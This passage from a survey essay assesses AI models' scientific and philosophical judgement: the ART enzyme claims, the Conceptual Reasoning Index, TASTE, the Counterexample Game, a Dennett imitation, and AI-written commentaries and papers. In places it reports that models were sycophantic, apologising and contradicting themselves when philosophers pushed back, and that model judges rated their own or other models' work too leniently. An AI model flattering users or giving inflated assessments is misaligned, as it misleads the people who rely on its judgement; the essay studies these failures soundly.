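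Who was first matters much less when the question is what language models can do. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Carl Scheele and Priestley did with oxygen, and the one who comes second has still shown the ability to make it. The claim for Claude would be weaker if Mestre's analyses had been in its training data, because the agent might then have been recalling the pattern, or might have known to look beside that enzyme.

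The evidence Anthropic has described doesn't by itself rule out such a leak. A transcript in which an agent remarks on a row of repeats could look the same whether or not the model had seen the pattern before. The internal signals show how Mythos 5 detects repeated DNA in general, but not why the agent was reading that stretch. A better test would be to give the same brief to a model trained before Mestre's conversations. The other 18 reports could help too. If some of them describe equally striking systems that nobody had worked on, a leak could explain at most one success, not the agents' ability to find such systems.

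#### Truth

The claims about ART differ in how well they meet the condition of truth. Anyone with the sequences can easily confirm that certain phages carry this enzyme next to a long array of repeats. Both Anthropic's experiments and published data support the claim that the array gives rise to short RNAs. The claim that these RNAs direct the enzyme is a hypothesis, and the claim that ART could be a new way to edit genes is speculation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the gene-editing possibility when he announced a "Claude-led discovery".

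Yoon and colleagues are more careful at the end of their abstract, where they write that language models can detect anomalies and drive analyses "to initiate biological discoveries". The evidence supports "initiate" much better than it supports "discovered a novel enzyme system".

#### Recognised significance

Experts have recognised ART as interesting, but not yet as important. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and don't show what the system is doing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks it is a real shift that the agents used their own judgement about the data, but says most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Mathematicians who object to proofs that nobody understands have a related complaint, though they at least know what has been proved.

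Anthropic argues that ART is significant because every known system with its features turned out to be programmable. This is some evidence, but the sample is small and probably biased. Biologists spend years on systems that look useful, so an array that does something dull is less likely to have a known function and appear on the list. The comparison is still a good reason to study ART, even though it is a poor basis for predicting what ART will do.

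#### Credit

Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, wrote that the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. That fairly describes the 21.5 hours of searching, but it is less accurate for the whole project. The scientists made an informed choice to have the agents search reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew, as Yoon and colleagues explain, that in bacteria these enzymes often work with a partner protein and with RNAs from the same stretch of DNA. ART fits this pattern, with a gene for a possible partner protein and an array that produces RNAs. The scientists also built the scaffold, reviewed the reports and did the laboratory work.

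Biologists have had software for finding repeats in DNA since the 1990s, and it could have found this array if someone had run it on the DNA beside the genes for these enzymes. Apparently nobody had, except perhaps Mestre's group. Claude's contribution was to notice the array when, on Anthropic's account, no one had asked it to look for one. This is the part of the case that best supports Anthropic, because it goes beyond the "grunt work" of sorting 200,000 enzymes, though it is much less than working out a mechanism, as Tang's group did.

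Mestre's suspicion about human direction matters here because much of the credit would go to the people if the brief had mentioned arrays of repeats, or if the team had tried a dozen briefs and published the one that worked. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development*, a review of AI in drug research, argues that since people will always be involved somewhere, what matters is whether their contribution is visible. It recommends logging prompts, input data, outputs and every time a person overrode the system.

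Agents don't automatically produce such a record in a form that outsiders can check. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, Baker, Cain and colleagues (2026) warn that agents improvising on local machines leave no verifiable trail, and propose running them on public computing systems where anyone can examine each action. This would help with a dispute like the one over ART if the trail included failed runs and earlier versions of the brief. To check what a model had absorbed in training, outsiders would also need access to the company's training records, which hold other users' private conversations as well as Mestre's.

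## Judging philosophical arguments

Biologists can run more experiments to find out what the ART array does, but whether people have free will is a conceptual question, so there is no known answer to mark a language model against. Cooper and colleagues instead compare a model's ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. They point out that philosophers have settled few big debates, but that both sides often agree about which arguments are important, which is why textbooks mostly teach arguments.

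Their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains 560 position texts and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 ratings in all, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines and students' philosophy coursework, and cover topics such as ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and the risks of AI. In the September 2025 version, models had written about half of the arguments. Cooper's group included some of these because the best models disagreed about how good they were, so the set is probably harder than a random sample.

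### Seven scores for one argument

A rater gives each argument seven scores from 0 to 1. The two most important are centrality, which is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false, and strength, which is how far the argument refutes those claims. Their product is the share of the position that the argument refutes. A product of 0.25 means that a reader who had been fully convinced of the position should now be a quarter less confident in it.

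Suppose that, under some position, X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would make Z true. The chance of Z is then 75%, since Z is false only if both are false. An argument that completely refutes X lowers the chance of Z to 50%, a third less than before. The argument's centrality is therefore one third, and its strength is 1. If it only made X half as likely, its strength would be 0.5, and its centrality times its strength would be one sixth.

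Raters often split the two scores differently. For example, one position is that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is good partly because it lets them vote honestly instead of strategically. In the argument against it, a voter named Alice likes candidate A slightly more than B and hates C. Her most honest vote is for both A and B. But if C has no chance and B might beat A, she does better to vote for A alone. Four experts rated this argument's strength from 0.55 to 0.94, because it isn't obvious how much of the position it attacks. Their overall ratings were much closer, between 0.27 and 0.35.

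The other scores cover whether the argument's claims are correct, whether its meaning is clear, how much of it is padding, whether it sticks to a single issue, and how good it is overall. Under the rubric, an appeal to authority, such as noting that most philosophers reject dualism, gets no credit for strength. Adding nine bad arguments to a good one lowers the correctness score but normally leaves centrality times strength unchanged, because the good argument still weakens its target just as much.

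### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish a moral conclusion, a view that goes back to David Hume and is usually called the is-ought gap. One position in the dataset tries to cross the gap with this argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

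The conclusion follows from the premises. The premises also look factual, since one reports what somebody believes and the other describes how accurate her beliefs are.

Cooper and colleagues give two objections to the argument. The good one is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. The bad objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The word appears there only in a report of what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks there are no moral obligations can still accept that she believes in one.

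Three experts rated both objections. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, rated the bad one as follows.

| Score | Bad objection, experts | Bad objection, Claude Opus 4 | Good objection, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight (padding) | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
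| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Claude agreed with the experts about everything except whether the objection was right. In its written analysis, it came close to the answer by noting that the first premise describes a belief, but then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content" anyway and called the objection devastating. This was one of Claude's largest mistakes on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical kind of mistake, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Putting rated examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

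The experts' low rating of the bad objection is easier to defend than their high rating of the good one. The philosopher Mark Nelson published a version of the Aunt Dahlia argument in 1995 as a serious challenge to the is-ought gap. A defender could reply to the good objection that if Aunt Dahlia had opinions only about the weather, the second premise would be an ordinary factual claim. Whether the premise makes a moral claim would then depend on what she happens to believe, which would be odd. Most philosophers would probably still side with the experts, but this reply is a reason to rate the good objection's strength below a perfect 1.00.

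### From ratings to a score

The LMCA score uses only the overall ratings. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, defines it as the Pearson correlation between the model's ratings and the average of the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. A model can score 100 without matching the experts' ratings, as long as its ratings rise in a straight line with theirs. For example, if the experts' average ratings for three arguments are 0, 0.5 and 1, a model that rates them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 100.

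Measuring the average error rewards cautious ratings. Suppose the experts rate every argument either 0 or 1, and a model picks the right side 80% of the time. If the model answers with 0s and 1s, its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error falls to about 0.16, although its judgement is no better. In 2025 only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that gave every argument the average rating, a little over 0.3.

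Correlation is also an imperfect measure, because a model can rate everything too generously without lowering its score. Models did this with scientific hypotheses in Bao's survey. A philosopher with ten objections to a theory could use such a model to find the best one, but not to find out whether it was strong enough to justify abandoning the theory.

### Consistency and decision theory

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues published on 12 August 2026. The other two tests make up 20% each, and neither requires experts to judge arguments.

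ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. For example, the probability of A must be at least as high as the probability of A and B together, because A is true whenever both are. Researchers might ask a model how likely it is that some AI system will be conscious by 2040, and ask a separate copy of the same model how likely it is both that this will happen and that most philosophers will accept it. If the answers are 20% and 30%, researchers can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about consciousness.

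Models generated nearly 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, and an automated process checked them. The index uses only the 567 that people also checked. A failure is good evidence that a model's opinions on a topic are unreliable. A pass is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would satisfy the rule about A and B without evaluating either claim.

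The other test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on the subject, wrote nearly all of them. The questions concern situations in which someone can predict what a model will do, or the model deals with copies of itself. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

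Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The expected payoff is $990,000 if you take only the closed box and $11,000 if you take both, so the theory recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the act that brings about the best outcome. Since the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, taking both always brings $1,000 more, so this theory recommends taking both. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right but agree about what each recommends.

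DTBench separates these two kinds of question. The 407 questions have answers that a second expert could check. Another 130 ask about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and Epoch AI notes that these don't count toward the scores because they have no objectively correct answers. So a high score shows that a model can work out what follows from a theory, which is a large part of philosophical training, but not that it can choose between theories.

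### The scores in August 2026

A score of 0 on the index corresponds to random guessing. A score of 100 isn't realistic, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with perfect judgement would score about 85 on LMCA and at or near 100 on the other two tests. Its weighted index score would then be about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of about two points. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 DTBench questions correctly, where random guessing would get 40%. DTBench is therefore no longer much use for separating the best models, though LMCA and ACCoRD still are. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling on LMCA in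 about August 2027.

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models are newer than the models tested here. If the trend has continued, the best of them should score a few points higher than Opus 5. But more capable models don't always score higher on the index. Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on many other tests but scored lower on this one, even though its score included Opus 5's answers to the questions it refused.

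### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a less abstract kind of judgement and found the models much weaker at it. The models had to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. Experiments could eventually show which proposal was more fruitful, but somebody has to decide which one to fund before then.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well on tests and then fail in use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

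Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When a researcher still felt strongly confident about a preference after discussion, researchers outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig's group then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate human agreement at 77%. For 50 of these pairs, another researcher had scored both proposals, and agreement was 83%.

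Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none did clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, random guessing could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so even Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues found two causes of the errors. The probability a model gave that one proposal was better could change by as much as 25 percentage points when the order of the proposals was swapped. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, against the rubric's instructions. This factor drove 42% of their choices when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions were different. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If the two figures for Fable 5 come from the same set-up, it was right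 on only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question.

In the comments on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had discussed and revised their judgements and the models had not. The reply was that a reasoning model can use its thinking time to reconsider, but that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. Both objections seem right, and they make the 60% a less reliable measure of how well Fable 5 can judge at its best. However, someone who pastes two proposals into a chatbot will be using something close to the tested version.

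These results are hard to reconcile with the steady rise on the index. Opus 5 had the highest index score but performed near chance on TASTE. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also performed near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general tests of agents.

One explanation is that the tasks differ. An LMCA argument attacks a stated position, and a careful reader can often find the flaw in the text, as with Aunt Dahlia, while judging a proposal requires guessing whether a technique will work and whether anyone will care. The TASTE proposals also all came from the same model, so they probably varied less in quality than the LMCA arguments, which came from students, philosophers and several models.

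Models that do poorly on TASTE may still show good research judgement elsewhere. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with about 2.3 times less computing (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). In *TasteVal*, the model saw the results of its choices as it went, which fits METR's finding that agents do best where progress is easy to verify.

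### Whether longer reasoning helps

In 2025, thinking for longer hardly improved models' judgements of philosophical arguments, though philosophy seems like a subject where it should help. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which only one model in each pair had an extended "thinking" stage. They gave each model two objections to the same position. If it preferred the worse one, its penalty was the difference between the experts' ratings of the two. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173.

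Thinking lowered the penalty in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. All the changes were small. The penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4, with a margin of error of around 0.02 on each figure.

Their best guess was that companies had trained the thinking stage mainly on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, and that the skill did not carry over to philosophy. This is plausible and fits what Wei says about verifiable tasks. But models without the thinking stage also wrote out an analysis before giving their scores, as Claude Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia. The experiment compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and the first few paragraphs of analysis may have provided most of the benefit.

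The 2025 result no longer holds for every model, at least on research proposals. Baig and colleagues report in TASTE that Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. It rose by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when the model had to score each proposal separately. The rise is only about 11 pairs out of 92, but luck is a less likely explanation because the rise appeared in both set-ups. No other model improved in both. The August index can't show whether higher effort improves judgments of philosophical arguments, because it tested every model only at maximum effort.

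### Agreeing with experts and being right

All of these scores for judgement measure agreement with particular people, and in LMCA mostly with one person, Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. There are 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the arguments must have only one. A model that had learned Cooper's tastes would do well on those arguments, whether or not her tastes were sound.

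Cooper and colleagues tested how much her ratings depended on her being the rater. They had four people rate the same 52 arguments, with two more rating some of them, and then spent seven or eight hours discussing the differences. Nobody was supposed to change a rating just because others disagreed. Afterwards, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Many of these disagreements had arisen because the raters read a text differently. The raters also came to agree closely on the strength of an argument whose conclusion some accepted and others rejected. This is the best evidence that they were rating the reasoning and not just marking down views they disliked.

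GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from the group's final ratings than the raters' first attempts were. Its average error across the scores was 0.169, compared with 0.081 to 0.127 for the raters. The comparison favors the raters slightly, because each of them contributed to the final average. They also work in the same small field, and several are close colleagues. Six philosophers with different training might agree with one another just as closely but disagree with this group.

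Some disagreements remained because they rested on differing intuitions. On one view, poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The objection compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither has ever been able to walk, so it seems strange to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Three experts rated this objection 0.70 or higher overall, and Cooper rated it 0.35. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that answered 0.70 would have looked wrong even though it agreed with most of the experts.

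A model might also score well by recognising who wrote an argument. In the 2025 version, the model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the experts had written themselves were almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues suspected that a judge could exploit this without following the reasoning. The raters did not see who had written each argument, but they could often tell when a model had, so the same prejudice may have affected the labels. To test how much the models' success depends on style, researchers could rewrite all the arguments in one style, as Si's group did with research proposals, and check whether the scores fell.

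A model that matched the experts perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. If it noticed a flaw that they had all missed, its score would fall. This limitation matters little while models still accept the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument. It matters more as they approach the ceiling, where a higher score could reflect either better judgement or closer imitation of the raters. TASTE already has this problem, because its labels record which proposals researchers preferred, and Si's experiment showed how unreliable such judgements of untested ideas can be. The researchers may have been wrong about some of the pairs on which Fable 5 disagreed with them.

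Rating arguments one at a time also leaves out the last step, deciding what to believe given all of them. Suppose two objections to utilitarianism would each, on its own, make a reader 30% less confident in it. Together they should leave the reader with 49% of the original confidence if they are independent, but 70% if they are the same objection in different words. Philosophers have to make such judgements about dozens of overlapping arguments, and a model could rate every one of them correctly and still combine them badly.

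## Writing philosophy: definitions, objections and papers

In the tests of judgement, the model only rated arguments that somebody else had written. Philosophers also have to write their own definitions, objections and papers. One of the oldest methods is conceptual analysis, in which a philosopher proposes a definition, looks for a counterexample and then revises the definition. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. Returning it would pay the debt but wouldn't be just, so the definition fails.

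Suppose we define lying as saying something you don't believe. An actor playing Hamlet says he is the prince of Denmark, which he doesn't believe, but he isn't lying, so the definition is too broad. The obvious repair is to add that the speaker wants the listener to believe what he says. But a student who knows that everyone has watched a video of her cheating might still say "I didn't cheat", with no hope of convincing anyone. Most people would call that a lie, so the repaired definition is too narrow. A better repair might drop the intention to deceive and require that the speaker present the claim as true, sincerely or not, which the student does and the actor doesn't.

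Some proposed counterexamples fail because the definition already handles them. For example, a tourist who gives wrong directions by mistake isn't lying, and even the first definition doesn't count this as a lie, because the tourist believes the directions. Adding a clause about honest mistakes would only make the definition longer.

### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes take turns attacking and repairing a definition to pass the time. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models do the same with ten nouns and ten verbs, including friend, game, sandwich, to lie and to forgive. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "A person you like who also likes you" for friend. One copy of a model then described a realistic case that the definition would get wrong, and another copy revised the definition to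 deal with it. The second copy was told not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions.

In one version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, played both roles for ten rounds. Each version had six separate runs per concept. In half of the runs, the models saw all earlier counterexamples and repairs, and in the other half they saw only the current definition.

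Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60% of the same cases. Of the five people's 300 verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those Opus had accepted a case that the person rejected.

Everyone accepted some of the counterexamples and rejected others. One definition called a game "an activity done for fun", and everyone accepted Opus's counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself but is still playing a game. Everyone rejected the claim that a rural family's nearest neighbours, two miles away, don't live in "close proximity". The raters and Opus replied that two miles can be close in the countryside.

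Another proposed counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus accepted the case, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify make-believe as a game. This appeal to authority would earn no credit under Cooper and colleagues' rubric.

The human raters also disagreed with one another. Under one definition, accusing someone means saying that they did something wrong. The counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it as an accusation that the definition missed, a fourth thought the definition covered it, and the fifth found the definition ambiguous. Any two raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the cases, and Opus agreed with individual raters on 57% to 72%. So Opus distinguished better counterexamples from worse ones about as well as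 a person did, but it accepted far too many.

### Longer definitions without greater accuracy

Over 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of how accurately the definitions captured their concepts rose a little in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Its ratings for conciseness fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. Opus accepted 48% of the counterexamples at the start and 9% at the end. Because Opus is a lenient judge, people would probably have accepted fewer.

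The accuracy ratings had stopped improving while the definitions kept growing, so the fall in valid counterexamples doesn't seem to be a sign of better definitions, which should be harder to attack. Invalid counterexamples probably explain much of the growth and the lack of improvement. If only one in ten counterexamples is valid, nine out of ten repairs address a problem the definition didn't have.

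Drucker and Mahowald made this worse by telling the repairing model to revise the definition, whereas a student can reply that the counterexample doesn't work. Letting the model refuse would be an easy improvement, though a judge as lenient as Opus would still accept many bad cases. A similar loop works in mathematics because Lean rejects every faulty proof, but here the model looking for faults was about as unreliable as the one writing the definitions.

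Drucker and Mahowald found that the models often repaired definitions poorly even when the counterexample was valid. They tended to add exceptions instead of rethinking the definition. With lying, this would mean adding "unless the speaker is an actor, is telling a joke or is reading aloud" instead of requiring that the speaker make a sincere claim or pretend to. Drucker and Mahowald also suspect that the models treat length as a sign of quality, a bias that other researchers have found when models act as judges.

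Some definitions kept returning to earlier versions. In one ten-round run, Opus added and then dropped the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, about four times. Forgetting doesn't seem to cause the models' difficulties, since Opus judged 35% of its own counterexamples valid when it had seen the full history of the run and 36% when it hadn't.

The share of counterexamples Opus accepted also varied by concept, and the differences were fairly consistent from run to run. Opus accepted 55% of its counterexamples to definitions of a neighbour but only 12% of those to definitions of a mistake. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things we call games have overlapping resemblances but no feature common to them all. If he was right, no number of rounds will produce a correct definition of "game", but that explanation is much less plausible for all 20 concepts.

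Nobody had people play the game under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better. Philosophers have improved their accounts of concepts such as causation, but over decades of work rather than 50 quick rounds. The accuracy ratings also came from Opus alone, and a better judge might have noticed improvements or faults that Opus missed. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the experiment. The results do show that repeatedly asking the tested models to criticise and revise their work stopped helping after about two rounds.

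### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

An earlier experiment tested whether a model could write like a particular philosopher. In 2022, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and Matthew Crosby fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected one answer from Dennett and four from the model for each. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

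*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), which Schwitzgebel and Strasser wrote with David Schwitzgebel, reports the results. The 25 experts on Dennett picked his answer 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time, and 98 people without this background did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing. On two of the ten questions, more experts picked one of the machine's answers than picked Dennett's.

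A score of 51% overstates how often the experts recognised Dennett's answer, because some of their guesses would have been lucky. If they recognised it 39% of the time and guessed at random otherwise, they would score about 51%, which is 39% plus a fifth of the remaining 61%.

*GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) describes two checks for whether the model copied Dennett's sentences. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found only 5% similarity between the model's answers and the comparison texts, and none of the flagged passages matched the training texts by Dennett. A direct search found five matching strings of seven words or more. Each was a stock phrase, such as "there is no such thing as a", or included the title of one of Dennett's books.

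So the model was writing new sentences in Dennett's style. But a successful imitation is weaker evidence of philosophical ability than a good new argument, because the test rewards sounding like Dennett. An answer that repeated one of his mistakes in his own style would score as well as one that repeated his best idea. If Dennett had tried out a new thought in one of his answers, experts might even have rejected that answer because it didn't sound like him.

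A new argument has to support its conclusion whoever wrote it and survive objections its author may not have expected, so resembling a philosopher's writing isn't enough. The participants in the Dennett experiment read single answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions, which would be the most likely way to expose an imitation. Schwitzgebel suggested that such texts might give readers new philosophical ideas even if the model has none, but he did not conclude that the model thinks like a philosopher.

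### What philosophers wanted from a discussion partner

One way to find out whether models give philosophers useful ideas is to ask philosophers. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 of them from 14 American departments. Those who had barely used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a philosophical topic they chose. A few interviewees saw limited uses, such as teaching undergraduates or getting to know a new subject. None thought the models of the time could reliably and conveniently help with the hard thinking in their work.

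One complaint was that the models set out every side of a question without taking one. The philosophers called them "bland", "boring" and "cowardly". Several found it easy to talk a model into contradicting itself. When they pointed out a problem, the model would apologise at length and offer a correction that sounded convincing but didn't fix it. A model's objections are much less useful if it drops them as soon as the user pushes back.

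They also complained that the models lacked curiosity. Most of the philosophers' ideas began with something puzzling in conversation or reading, often before they could say exactly what the problem was. The models instead gave finished answers to well-formed questions. One philosopher compared talking to a model with conducting an interview, because its replies never expressed puzzlement or included a question about the other person's views.

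Ye and colleagues summed up the missing qualities as initiative and selfhood, which includes memory, beliefs and consistency. They proposed three roles for better systems: the Interlocutor, the Monitor and the Respondent. The interviews show that GPT-4 was a poor discussion partner, but some of its faults may come from how companies design and train chatbots rather than from a limit on what language models can do. For example, a scaffold can supply memory, and posttraining could make a model more willing to defend a position.

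Opinions were already more divided by the end of that year. Daily Nous' *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024) quotes Rebecca Lowe, who has a doctorate in philosophy, on her conversations with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. She found them more philosophical than many of her conversations with professional philosophers, though other conversations with philosophers had been much better. This is one person's impression, and a doctorate requires a long piece of original work as well as good conversation.

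A longer study suggests that philosophers' standards change as they get to know the models. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years, interviewing them and asking them to assess anonymised philosophical responses. Over time, the scholars gave the models more credit for formal competence, but also set clearer limits on what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

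A sceptic could say that the scholars were changing their standards to protect their profession. But people often discover what they value in an activity only when something with most of its outward features disappoints them. One test of these explanations would be for the scholars to write down in advance what would count as philosophical thinking, then judge a mixture of human and machine texts without knowing which was which.

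### Commentaries for a dollar each

Masashi Takeshita and Arata Matsuda's *AI哲学者* (2026; Japanese for "AI philosopher") describes a system they built to write whole philosophy papers. They limited it to commentaries, which are short papers responding to a single published article. Philosophers expect an author to engage closely with earlier work, much of which is hard for software to find and read. A commentary mostly avoids this problem because the system needs only the article it is responding to.

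The system works in four stages. It produces five ideas for a commentary and picks the one it rates highest, plans the paper paragraph by paragraph, writes an opening sentence and notes for each paragraph, and then writes the full text of 3,000 to 4,000 words. At each stage, the model evaluates its draft and revises it once. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a commentary cost about a dollar.

Takeshita and Matsuda tested the system on an article of their own so they could assess the results in detail. The article is about intuition pumps, Dennett's term for thought experiments designed to draw out a particular intuition. Some are deceptive, in that small changes to the story produce a conflicting intuition. Takeshita and Matsuda had argued that philosophers can still use the deceptive ones if they find a way to decide which intuition to trust, perhaps by consulting AI systems or combining many people's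 responses. One machine-written commentary replied that they had not shown why an intuition chosen by either method would deserve more authority than the conflicting ones.

That is a sensible objection, and it addresses what the article says. It is also one of the easiest kinds to make, since a critic can say of almost any proposal that it isn't fully justified. GPT-5.2 criticised the article's reasoning in all five runs, with similar ideas each time. The smaller GPT-5-mini produced more varied ideas but got lower marks.

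GPT-5.2 marked the commentaries using a rubric for grading philosophy papers, and gave its own more than 85 out of 100. Since a model might favour its own writing, Takeshita and Matsuda repeated the marking with GPT-5, which also ranked GPT-5.2's commentaries first. This makes the ranking of the three models more believable, but both judges could still be giving marks that are too high, as Opus did with counterexamples.

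Takeshita and Matsuda also read the commentaries and thought the summaries of their article were hard to distinguish from a human researcher's. They found the criticism clear and well organised but sometimes shallow. They knew a machine had written all the commentaries, and they have left a blind review by other philosophers for later.

A newer system, Pensatura, keeps its arguments so that later inquiries can build on them. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) reports that he and Caleb Ontiveros have a working prototype, which for now covers philosophical questions about AI research. It records an argument's premises separately from the claim that they support the conclusion, so that an objection can target either. It also uses Lean to check arguments it has formalized. This can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow, but not a bad premise. A formal version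 of the Aunt Dahlia argument would pass whether or not its second premise contains a hidden moral claim.

### A published article with a human supervisor

In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the writing. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his part to "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". The journal article lists Goldstein as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. The journal's publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI systems as authors, according to Svensson (2026) in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Swedish for "Should philosophers use AI more?").

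Publication in a leading journal is better evidence of quality than a model's mark for its own work. But the journal knew how Goldstein had produced the article. Linacre (2026) explains in *Philosophically speaking* that the journal published it to start a debate about scholarship, so the decision wasn't purely a judgement of quality. The thesis and some of the arguments were also Goldstein's, so the article is better evidence of Claude's ability to develop and write up a philosopher's idea than of its ability to find one. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that the journal has since banned AI-authored content.

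Other philosophers use models less openly. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He warns that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts. Even an exact figure wouldn't show how much of the thinking came from a model, because detectors respond to wording, and a philosopher may have used a model only to polish the prose of her own argument.

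### The first AI Philosophy Competition

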